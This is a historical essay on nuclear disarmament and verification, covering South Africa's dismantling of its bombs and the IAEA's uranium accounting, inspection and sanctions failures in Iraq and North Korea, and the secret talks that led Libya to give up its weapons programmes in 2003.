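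Pauly's view, that white leaders did not want a Black-majority government to inherit nuclear weapons, fits the dates better. Stumpf's talk does not mention this motive, but an official who had served both governments would have had reason to leave it out. However, de Klerk's government handed the ANC the uranium from the bombs, and Pauly says South Africa still has enough for up to six devices. If that government had cared only about who would control the bomb, it should have wanted the uranium gone too. Still, finished weapons in a country on the edge of civil conflict were a more urgent worry than uranium under IAEA inspection.

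The argument that sanctions led South Africa to disarm depends largely on what de Klerk said at a cabinet retreat in December 1989. After a briefing on oil shortages and foreign debt, he told his ministers that the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but should negotiate before it had to yield. However, he had approved the dismantling plan a month earlier, and the negotiations he had in mind were about political power. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, but the five conditions he had given de Klerk for lifting them all concerned apartheid, and included freeing political prisoners and repealing racial laws.

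De Klerk also wanted other countries to accept South Africa again, and he told Stumpf to get as much international credibility as possible out of joining the treaty. This goal helps explain why South Africa later opened so much to inspectors. It is hard to separate this motive from the effect of sanctions, because a government that wants to regain its trade and its seat at international meetings is partly responding to having lost them.

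If outsiders had forced the decision to dismantle the bombs, it should have followed a new threat or a better offer. In that case, cabinet papers from the autumn of 1989 should show ministers comparing the punishment they expected with and without the bombs. The government would also probably have kept its weapons until it got something in return.

The known evidence suggests that South Africa disarmed because of domestic change rather than outside pressure. In December 1989 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could still offer it little for joining the NPT while apartheid lasted. But South Africa had a new president with different plans for the country. He then had the bombs dismantled in secret, so he could not have traded them for anything. Pauly's book also attributes the decision to domestic change, even though the book is about how coercion works and a clear case of it would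 have suited him.

Sanctions may still have contributed indirectly, if they helped persuade white leaders to end apartheid and the end of apartheid led those leaders to scrap the bombs. But sanctions would then have worked by helping to change the whole political system, and few governments that want a rival to disarm can count on that. The same question about motives comes up with Libya in 2003.

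### Checking the uranium

De Klerk still had to convince other countries that South Africa had declared all its bomb material. On 20 September 1991, four days after the country signed its inspection agreement, the IAEA's General Conference called for a check that the declaration was complete, according to *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos. By then the weapons uranium was stored as ingots in a safe. Inspectors could weigh the ingots, but they also had to establish whether there had once been more uranium.

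The inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium the pilot enrichment plant had made since the 1970s. Luckily, its staff had broken their own rules and kept 15 years of operating records, which the inspectors used to recalculate the plant's output with hand calculators. South Africa would not let them take the records away but gave them samples. The FBI and agencies in other countries tested the ink and paper, and all of them reported that the samples were as old as they should be. One inspector had never doubted that the records were genuine, because he had come to recognise the habits of the people who wrote the entries and did not think anyone could fake those.

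The records also showed when the plant could not have been making bomb material. In August 1979 a chemical reaction in the process gas shut it down for eight months, and it did not produce highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. For half of 1986 it made low-enriched uranium for Koeberg instead. Inspectors used thousands of these records to estimate the most the plant could have produced, and compared this with the amount South Africa had declared.

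They also checked the total by mass balance. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use. An enrichment plant divides it into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a much larger stream of waste with less. All the uranium-235 that enters must end up in the product or the waste, or be lost inside the plant. If inspectors know the other quantities, they can calculate how much went into the product.

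South Africa had measured the waste least accurately. Stumpf says that more than 270 cylinders of it held far more uranium-235 in total than the highly enriched uranium did. Because the waste was worth so little, the plant's staff had never mixed the contents evenly or analysed them precisely.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a plant has 100 tonnes of uranium waste and its records give an average uranium-235 content of 0.30 percent, or 300 kg. If the true content is 0.29 percent, the waste contains only 290 kg. This error of 0.01 percentage points hides 10 kg of uranium-235, enough for about 11 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The operators could have kept that much back for a bomb and the accounts would still balance. If the records instead gave 0.29 percent when the true figure was 0.30, an honest plant would appear to have lost 10 kg.

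The inspectors therefore had to measure some of the waste themselves. Thousands of drums of uranium scrap and used filters stood on a hill where cobras and pythons lived. Random sampling sometimes required the team to get out the last drum in the last row, which Perricos admits they had trouble doing.

Scientists had no good physical test to replace the missing measurements or the plant logs. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) says that nobody had yet established a forensic method for verifying past enrichment, and proposes looking for radiation damage in a plastic used in enrichment equipment. If the plant's staff had followed their rules and thrown the logs away, the IAEA would have had far less evidence. Robert Kelley took part in the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, summarizing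 Kelley, cautions that success in those countries does not guarantee success in the next one.

### Checking the bombs

After De Klerk's speech, the inspectors also had to confirm that the weapons and the programme were gone. Officials had destroyed most of the design documents but kept the dismantling lists, some damaged parts and the logbooks showing how crews had built each device. Inspectors compared the serial numbers on the parts with those in the logbooks. South Africa restricted who could see the design details, and the logbooks were in Afrikaans, so Perricos brought a Norwegian colleague who had lived in the Belgian town of Mol and could follow the language. They spent about four days in a vault checking papers.

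The team checked the uranium by comparing Armscor's records with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had supplied the material and taken it back. The two sets agreed, and the IAEA concluded that all of the highly enriched uranium had been returned. But the staff had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experiments, because they thought of it as ordinary metal. There were also no records of how crews had taken apart the non-nuclear components of the demonstration device.

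South Africa had offered inspectors access to any place at any time, which Stumpf qualifies as "within reason". They interviewed the programme's senior staff and visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. They went to the bomb vaults, an abandoned coal mine that had briefly held the first device, and the Kalahari test site. In July 1993 they watched workers fill the two test shafts there with sand and concrete.

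The remaining weapons records then had to be destroyed too, because they could have helped someone build the bombs again. According to Perricos, trucks took them into the desert, where the team burned them. He could not rule out that copies existed. His own notes went into the safe of the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and he no longer knows where they are. Destroying the records made the programme harder to restart but also meant that nobody could fully repeat his check.

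### A careful verdict

In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete, but it found discrepancies in the uranium-235 balance at both of the country's enrichment plants. A year later it had reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant to a level that normal uncertainties in old records could explain. It then found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The discrepancy at the second plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations, was still unexplained. The IAEA also saw no indication that any sensitive weapons parts remained in usable form.

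When South Africa later gave Blix a ploughshare made from parts of a bomb, he explained that the IAEA had drafted the wording carefully because categorical statements are impossible in this kind of verification (*Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*). The agency formally confirmed the dismantling in August 1994, four months after the election that made Mandela president.

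The IAEA took much longer to reach a conclusion about the country as a whole. South Africa gave inspectors wider powers in 2002, and the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Pauly says that inspectors first had to open and measure every waste drum. The work took 19 years, even though South Africa was cooperating and had kept its logs.

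No outside inspectors made a comparable check of South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programmes. The government ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 but developed them in the 1980s and reportedly used some. It closed the chemical programme before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. The IAEA had no authority over either programme, the OPCW did not begin work until 1997, and the biological weapons treaty has never had an inspection agency.

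## 1991 to 2003: Iraq and North Korea, where enforcement failed

Some of the IAEA inspectors who checked South Africa's logbooks also went to Iraq and North Korea in those years. South Africa's government wanted them to believe its declaration and helped them check it. Iraq hid as much as it could at first, and later could not prove that it had stopped. North Korea let inspectors watch one site closely and kept them out of most others.

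Iraq is an odd failure because it did disarm. But the states that had demanded this did not believe it had happened, kept sanctions in place for almost thirteen years and finally invaded.

### What Resolution 687 demanded

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April 1991 with only Cuba voting against, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare these weapons and materials. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors could also choose to inspect sites that Iraq had not declared, which American and Soviet inspectors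 could not do under the INF Treaty.

The sanctions the Council had imposed after the invasion stayed in force. They hurt Iraq badly because it had imported about 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met all the weapons demands and approved a plan for war compensation. The paragraph set no date, and the United States or Britain could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree. Another paragraph made relief on imports depend on Iraq's "policies and practices" in general. Iraq therefore could not tell exactly what it had to do to end the sanctions.

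### Weapons destroyed with and without witnesses

Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, told officials to declare only what outsiders already knew. Iraq had fired chemical weapons and missiles at Iran in the 1980s, so it could not deny having them, but it left out its biological weapons and most of its nuclear programme. Inspectors soon photographed trucks removing uranium enrichment equipment from a base they had come to inspect. Iraq denied for several days that the programme existed, then admitted it. Without the Gulf War, Iraq would probably have built a nuclear weapon in the 1990s, even though the IAEA had been inspecting its declared reactors.

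Iraqi leaders still had many undeclared weapons. In the summer of 1991 they secretly destroyed these, along with many of the records, and they did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles but concealed another 85 and all its biological weapons. Officials later said they had expected an attack if they admitted to having more.

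UNSCOM (1998) reported that its inspectors had overseen the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant. The IAEA had Iraq destroy eight buildings at Al-Atheer, where scientists had worked on bomb design, and the last highly enriched uranium left the country in February 1994. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993. The United Nations (2006) concluded that the monitoring essentially kept the banned programmes from reviving while inspectors were present.

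Iraq's secret destruction of weapons made a complete account impossible. Iraq said it had filled about 130,000 chemical munitions between 1981 and 1991 and used more than 101,000 of them in combat, according to UN News' *UN releases report on Iraq's chemical weapons programme*. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry records that UNSCOM could not account for 550 munitions filled with mustard agent, mainly because Iraq had destroyed so much without witnesses. Those 550 equal about half a percent of the number Iraq said it had used. An error of that size in wartime records could explain the gap, but so could a hidden stockpile.

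Inspectors in South Africa had dated logbooks to help them with a similar problem, but Iraq had burned, blown up and buried much of its evidence. In early 2003 it was still digging for the remains of 157 biological bombs that it said it had destroyed in 1991. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, the excavations had accounted for 128 of them by the time of the war.

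### The cheater's dilemma

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes the problem Iraq's leaders had created for themselves. Admitting more would confirm that they had lied and make sanctions relief less likely, but continued denial would also keep the sanctions in place.

In 1995, for example, Iraqi officials argued over whether to admit to the biological weapons programme, of which UNSCOM had strong evidence. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it, since Iraq had already admitted to so much else. Kamil objected that earlier declarations had disguised the biological work as part of the chemical programme, so a confession would reopen every file. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture based on Iraqi and UN papers, describes the result as a bureaucratic compromise. In July, Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents in large quantities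 but claimed it had never put them into weapons, which was hard to believe.

Kamil fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995 after a family quarrel and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Saddam's officials quickly gathered the hidden documents, left them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. A CIA review after the 2003 invasion judged this a genuine attempt at disclosure and found that major concealment had ended that year. But at the time, the documents mainly showed that Iraq had been lying for four years, and foreign governments assumed it was hiding more.

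Saddam also had trouble getting his own staff to obey. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers pleaded with subordinates to cooperate with inspectors and told them the order was real. Some scientists still hid documents at home, either to sell them or because they expected the government to fall.

The CIA had already concluded in October 1991 that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, and less because it feared exposure. This was a reasonable judgement at the time. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, recalled that Saddam had ordered it to resume straight after the war. By 1993, however, Obeidi thought the deceptions were mostly a reaction to foreign pressure. The CIA never seriously reconsidered its conclusion. In its own review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), it later faulted its analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi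 prism".

### What Saddam told his advisers

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes in 2003. Pauly uses them to argue that Iraq stopped making concessions because its leaders came to believe that no concession would end the sanctions.

Saddam was already complaining in August 1991 that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. But he still hoped for sanctions relief, and accepted long-term monitoring in 1993 partly to get it. When relief did not come, he moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994 to try to force it, then backed down. In early 1995 Aziz told him that once the Americans ran out of technical objections they would find political ones. Later Saddam told his advisers more than once that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

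American officials gave him good reason to think so. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. About a week before Iraq ended its cooperation on 5 August 1998, Saddam told colleagues that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw", and that inspectors might take another ten years over the last five percent of the work. Congress made regime change official American policy that October, too late to have caused the August decision, but the law must have confirmed Saddam's suspicions. Inspectors left in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq.

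The tapes are unusually good evidence because Saddam did not make them for foreigners. He could still have been performing for the people in the room, and Braut-Hegghammer reports that some of his senior officials did not believe him when he said the weapons were gone. A different explanation is that defiance now carried a smaller penalty. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions step by step, and from late 1995 Iraq accepted a UN programme that let it sell some oil for food and medicine. Saddam may have thought he could outlast the sanctions, but this fits poorly with his concessions after Kamil's defection, when international support for sanctions was already fading. Pauly argues that Saddam made those concessions because he now thought the Americans knew his secrets, so he had less to lose by admitting them.

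Pauly acknowledges that his theory fails in one place. In November 2002 Saddam let inspectors return, although he had less reason than ever to expect any reward. The threat of invasion seems to have achieved what four years of sanctions and occasional bombing had not. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors by then, described an almost frantic Iraqi effort to find evidence and witnesses.

By then it was probably too late to prevent an invasion. President George W. Bush said privately in March 2003 that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides scholars into those who think the war was mainly about weapons and terrorism and those who think it was about preserving American dominance. If the second group is right, even a perfect declaration would not have saved Saddam. The invasion began that month and also alarmed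 Libya's Muammar Qaddafi. American search teams found some old shells but no active programmes or stockpiles.

### A monitored freeze in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams, but samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

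In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors select the ones that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. President Bill Clinton's government considered sanctions and an air strike. In June, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and restarted negotiations.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactor, its fuel plant and the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, and to stop building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. It also promised to arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of these was running. North Korea would eventually dismantle its old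 reactors, and the two countries would move towards normal relations.

The agreement let North Korea put off settling the dispute over whether it had declared all its past plutonium until much of the first new reactor was built, just before the reactor's main nuclear parts arrived. The Americans thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and for eight years inspectors had no way to find out.

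The inspectors could still confirm the freeze, which held from 1994 until December 2002. Demetrius Perricos recalls in PNNL's interviews that the North Koreans gave them no help. The buildings were unheated, and at 30 degrees below zero nobody dared touch the stair rail. American crews sealed the fuel rods in canisters. The agreement's most lasting result was that the two larger reactors decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them. Those reactors could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

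### Late reactors and secret centrifuges

The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to build the new reactors, but it did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The fuel oil often came late, partly because many Republicans in Congress disliked the agreement and limited its funding. Washington eased most of its trade sanctions only in 2000. North Korea caused some of the delay itself, by sending a submarine with commandos into South Korean waters in 1996 and firing a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998.

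Outside the frozen sites, inspectors had little access. When the United States suspected a secret reactor under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, it needed months of talks, and supplied more food aid, before Americans could visit in May 1999. They found empty tunnels. Meanwhile, North Korea was getting uranium enrichment equipment from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Enrichment offered a second route to a bomb, without Yongbyon's reactor.

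In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials about enrichment. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The consortium stopped supplying oil in November. In December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It then extracted plutonium from the stored rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

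Supporters of the American decision blame North Korea. It had promised in the Agreed Framework to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, and the NPT required it to declare such work. They say North Korea took the oil while preparing another way to build a bomb. Critics blame Washington for moving so slowly on the reactors and normal relations that North Korea had reason to hedge. They also fault Bush for putting the country in his "axis of evil" in January 2002 and then stopping the oil without a plan to protect the freeze.

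Part of the critics' case fails because North Korea was buying centrifuge technology in the late 1990s, before Bush took office. His speech cannot explain those purchases, though the earlier delays might. There are no recordings like Saddam's to show whether North Korea had always meant to cheat. But even if Washington was right about the cheating, its response was a mistake. The enrichment plant was probably years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, whereas North Korea could extract enough plutonium for several bombs from the rods within months.

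### What the two cases had and lacked

Iraq faced more intrusive inspections than North Korea and, in 1991, a nearly united Security Council. But it had no believable promise of sanctions relief, and by secretly destroying weapons it had removed the evidence that could have shown when disarmament was complete. By the mid-1990s the permanent members disagreed about whether partial compliance should earn partial relief, and the United States could block such relief.

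North Korea had substantial inducements to comply, but the promised benefits came too slowly to give either side much confidence in the next step. Although inspectors could easily confirm that its plutonium plants were shut, they had no right to search the rest of the country. The United States had South Korea and Japan as partners, but China opposed strong pressure. When the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, the Council imposed no penalty.

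## 1998 to 2011: Libya gives up its weapons programmes

On 19 December 2003, nine months after American troops invaded Iraq, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American and British experts flew out the most sensitive items within weeks. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Qaddafi, the leader who had made the decision. Some people cite Libya as evidence that threats can disarm a government, and others as evidence that no government should trust the promises that accompany such threats.

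Qaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and began looking for a nuclear weapon the following year. China, Pakistan and India refused to sell him one. Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union insisted on it before supplying a research reactor, but kept experimenting in secret. Around 1990 Libya also made about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a chemical that blisters the skin and lungs, in a hidden part of a drug factory at Rabta.

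Qaddafi's government also supported terrorism. In April 1986 Libyan-backed bombers killed three people at a West Berlin nightclub, and American aircraft struck Libya ten days later, hitting one of Qaddafi's homes. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people.

### Separating Lockerbie from the weapons

By 1992 Libya faced two sets of sanctions. The United States had imposed the first set, mostly in the 1980s. The UN Security Council added an arms and air travel embargo after Libya refused to hand over two intelligence officers charged with the Lockerbie bombing.

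Early in 1992 Libya sent messages through two former American officials to find out whether giving up its weapons would help. The State Department told one of them, the former senator Gary Hart, that there would be no discussions until Libya turned over the suspects. A senior Libyan official later told Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer that the cool reception suggested Libya would get no reward for abandoning its nuclear programme. In 1995 Libya decided to revive the programme, and in 1997 it ordered 20 complete gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from A. Q. Khan's network.

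In August 1998, the United States and Britain separated their dispute with Libya over the Lockerbie bombing from the one over its weapons. They offered to try the two suspects before a Scottish court in the Netherlands and to suspend the UN sanctions as soon as the men arrived. The American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*, treats this separation as essential to the later deal, but says that Washington saw it at the time as a practical way out. Russia, the Arab League and Nelson Mandela were pressing for a compromise, and support for the UN sanctions was falling.

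Qaddafi suspected a trap, so UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had to assure him in writing that the two governments would not use the trial to undermine his government. The suspects landed in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

Secret talks between Libya, the United States and Britain began in Geneva the next month, with Martin Indyk leading for the Americans. According to Indyk (2004), in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand*, Libya proposed at the first meeting to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and open its facilities to inspectors. He describes this as an offer to surrender its weapons programmes, which is broader than the details he gives. Libya repeated the offer on chemical weapons in October. The Americans did not pursue the offer because they wanted Lockerbie settled first and thought the nuclear programme barely existed. They suspended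 the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential campaign.

They were wrong about the nuclear programme. In September 2000 Libya received two more advanced centrifuges and had 10,000 more on order. Libya's offer on chemical weapons may have been sincere, but it was clearly not ready to give up all its weapons programmes.

George W. Bush's government resumed the talks in 2001. American and British officials gave the Libyans a "script" of what they had to do and say to settle Lockerbie, according to Flynt Leverett, who was then on the State Department's planning staff (*Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb*, 2004). In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each person killed, and the Security Council then ended its sanctions for good. Throughout these talks the Americans repeated that lifting their own sanctions depended on what Libya did about its weapons.

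### The secret talks of 2003

British emissaries raised the subject of Libya's weapons with Qaddafi in the second half of 2002. Meanwhile, his son Saif was trying to set up his own intelligence channel, according to Miller's *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*. In March 2003 Saif and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service, told MI6, its British counterpart, that they wanted to "clear the air". A senior MI6 officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, the day the Iraq war began.

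*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) reconstructs what followed, using interviews with nine former officials. William Tobey had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff. Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, gave the job to their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met the Libyans in April, May and August and made little progress. The Libyans asked for a sign of good faith and for non-aggression pacts. Kappes told them they would get nothing until outsiders had verified that the programmes were gone.

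In early September Qaddafi met the two men in an office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He ranted for about fifteen minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". But he angrily denied having banned weapons and would accept only "visits" by experts, not inspections.

Bush and Blair also kept the talks from people who might have wrecked them. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, had wanted Bush to include Libya in the "axis of evil". He heard about the deal only when it was nearly done. They did not tell Israel, which could have bombed Libya. Before the April meeting, Kappes and Allen were waiting for the Libyans in a Geneva hotel when Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, walked into the breakfast room. Allen hurried out to steer the Libyans to another floor.

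The breakthrough came in October. American and British spies had penetrated Khan's network and knew that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 3 October, with German and Italian help, they had the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials removed five 40-foot containers that were labelled as used machine parts but held thousands of centrifuge components. Bolton, who knew about the seizure but not the talks, planned a press conference, but the CIA director, George Tenet, stopped him. On 7 October Allen showed Kusa the evidence in private.

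Within two weeks Libya let in a team of American and British experts for ten days. They learned a good deal about Libya's missiles and chemical weapons, but the Libyans still claimed that their nuclear work was for electricity. On 20 November, at a hotel in the Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's nuclear programme. Kappes said that in other circumstances the secretary of state might have talked about it at the UN. He then passed on a message from Bush expressing a "personal desire for friendship".

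The experts returned from 1 to 12 December. This time the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons, and they handed over the warhead designs Khan had sold them. The Arms Control Association reported that the teams saw dozens of sites over the two visits.

American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein the day after the experts left. On 16 December officials met at a London club to agree on the wording of Libya's announcement. The Libyans wanted to start by discussing sanctions, and Robert Joseph, the senior White House official present, told them, "That's not what we're here to talk about." After six hours they had a text, but Qaddafi hesitated.

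Blair telephoned Qaddafi on 18 December. Qaddafi said he did not want to look as if he had surrendered, and that he feared the United States would attack if he admitted to having the weapons. Blair promised to respond positively if Qaddafi made a clear statement. The next day Libya's foreign minister announced the decision, and Qaddafi endorsed it in one written sentence.

### Why Qaddafi agreed

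Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the war in Iraq. During the 2004 election campaign Cheney told voters that Qaddafi had come forward five days after American troops caught Saddam. Fear certainly played some part. Kappes thought that the speed of the American victory in Afghanistan had deeply impressed the Libyans, and Joseph sensed in London that Saddam's capture was weighing on them. Qaddafi also seemed to lose interest in a deal in the weeks after the September meeting in Tripoli, when the American occupation of Iraq faced serious resistance.

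But the timing of the capture does not support Cheney. The Libyans had shown the experts their warhead designs before it happened, and afterwards Qaddafi almost backed out. The events of 2001 are even harder to explain if fear was the main cause. Libya's foreign minister recalled that Bush sent word through Algeria's president that if Libya did not get rid of its weapons, he would destroy them "and destroy everything with no discussion". In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant.

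Leverett makes a different objection, that Libya approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the invasion was plainly coming by then.

Indyk and Leverett attribute Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes mainly to economic need and years of diplomacy. In 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s. American companies had built much of its oil industry, and American sanctions cut off spare parts. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were reconditioning discarded parts from junkyards. Qaddafi had also survived a coup attempt in 1993 and an Islamist insurgency, and reformers in his government blamed Libya's isolation for the bad economy that fed this unrest.

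This explains well why Libya wanted a deal, but the pressure was easing by the time it gave in. Oil revenue averaged almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003, about double the 1998 figure. Both men were also defending diplomacy they had taken part in, just as Bush and Cheney were defending a war. Leverett says that American officials explicitly offered sanctions relief in exchange for disarmament. Tobey's account of the final talks describes a vaguer arrangement, in which Libya had to commit first and trust that the rewards would follow.

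Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, call the case the strongest success for coercive diplomacy since the Cuban missile crisis. They explain it by three criteria:

- Proportionality means that the demand fits the means. A state that is willing to use only sanctions and limited force can ask for a change of policy, but it should not expect a government to give up power.
- Reciprocity means that both sides understand which concession earns which benefit. The target should neither expect the benefit for free nor doubt that it will come.
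- Coercive credibility means that the target believes refusal will be costly.

Ronald Reagan's policy met only the third of these criteria. His government bombed Libya, but it wanted to remove Qaddafi and offered him nothing he could accept. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton dropped that aim and won UN backing for sanctions, but they refused to bargain for most of the 1990s. In Jentleson and Whytock's account, American policy met all three criteria from 1999, and Libya's weakened economy and domestic politics made Qaddafi more willing to respond.

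Their account fits the long record better than explanations based on fear or poverty. It fits the last few years less well, because Libya made its biggest nuclear purchase when the policy was supposedly already in balance. A partial answer is that the United States and Britain did not press hard on the weapons until late 2002.

Pauly thinks the missing element was a coercive assurance that Qaddafi would be safe if he complied. He rates how the threats and promises looked from Tripoli at seven dates:

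| Date | Credibility of threats | Severity of threats | Credibility of assurance | Nuclear concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Low | Low | Not rated | No |
| 1986 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1995 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1998 | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2001 | Higher | High | Low | No |
| March 2003 | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |
| December 2003 | Higher | Higher | High | Yes |

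Pauly's case for the importance of assurance rests on the last four rows, where the threats grew and Libya conceded nothing until the assurances improved. He does not claim that assurance explains every row. In 1980 Libya counted on Soviet protection. From 1986 to 1998, he argues, the United States still wanted to remove Qaddafi, so there was nothing to bargain over, though Jentleson and Whytock date the end of that aim to 1991.

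The ratings make this look simpler than it was. Pauly assigned them knowing the outcome, and assurance is high in only one row. The Americans and British also kept the seizure of the BBC China quiet, which showed Qaddafi that they were not looking for an excuse to attack. But the seizure itself showed him that his supplier was compromised and his programme would be much harder to finish, which was a reason to give it up whether or not he trusted either government.

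Saif supports Pauly's reading. He said the discreet handling of the seizure had reassured his father, and that "we realized that we were dealing with friends". But he said this after the deal, when it suited Libya to describe it as one between friends. Qaddafi reportedly reacted to the Iraq war by telling his foreign minister, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD." That remark is more convincing, because it reflects badly on him.

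Pauly admits that there is little direct evidence of how the Libyans viewed the effort to exclude Bolton and Israel. Nobody knows what became of Libya's records after 2011, so historians have nothing like the Iraqi tapes to check these recollections against. From what is known, sanctions gave Qaddafi a reason to want a deal, and the threats probably made a deal more urgent. Neither was enough by itself, and in the last weeks his main worry was whether a confession would be used against him.

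### How much Libya gave up

Sceptics say, with plenty of evidence, that Libya traded away a programme that did not work. Agents who visited the sites in 2003 told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that they had seen one working centrifuge and no enriched uranium. A plant for preparing uranium, which a Japanese company had supplied in 1986 without assembly instructions, lay in parts until 1998. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, describes the programme in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, largely because the Libyan state was so weak.

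Pauly replies that Qaddafi's own view of it is what matters. Saif and Matuq both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been about five years from a bomb. She considers this estimate unrealistic but thinks senior officials may have believed it. Other officials told her that the programme had not amounted to much and that Libya got a lot in return for giving it up.

Saif and Matuq had reason to exaggerate, because the estimate made Libya's sacrifice look bigger. The payments to Khan are better evidence. A government that thought its programme was worthless would hardly have spent more than $100 million on an enrichment plant in 2001 or 2002 and kept taking deliveries until October 2003. Pauly is probably right that Qaddafi valued the programme, but Qaddafi was giving up the hope of a bomb, which is easier to give up than finished weapons like those South Africa destroyed.

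### Taking the programmes apart

The United States and Britain moved quickly in case Qaddafi changed his mind. Their first joint team reached Tripoli on 18 January 2004, and four days later a chartered aircraft flew the warhead designs out of the country. Further shipments removed uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich), the centrifuges and the guidance systems of Libya's Scud missiles. By September, everything Libya had bought from Khan's network was gone.

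At first the teams had at most fifteen members, ten Americans and five Britons. The Libyans housed them at a religious centre outside Tripoli and drove them in government BMWs. The teams worked in Libya for two or three weeks at a time, then went home to translate documents and plan the next visit. Junior Libyan officials were often afraid to open a site or hand over a file without permission, so the American in charge, Donald Mahley, set up a committee of people close to Qaddafi who could grant it. The teams got into every suspect site they asked to see.

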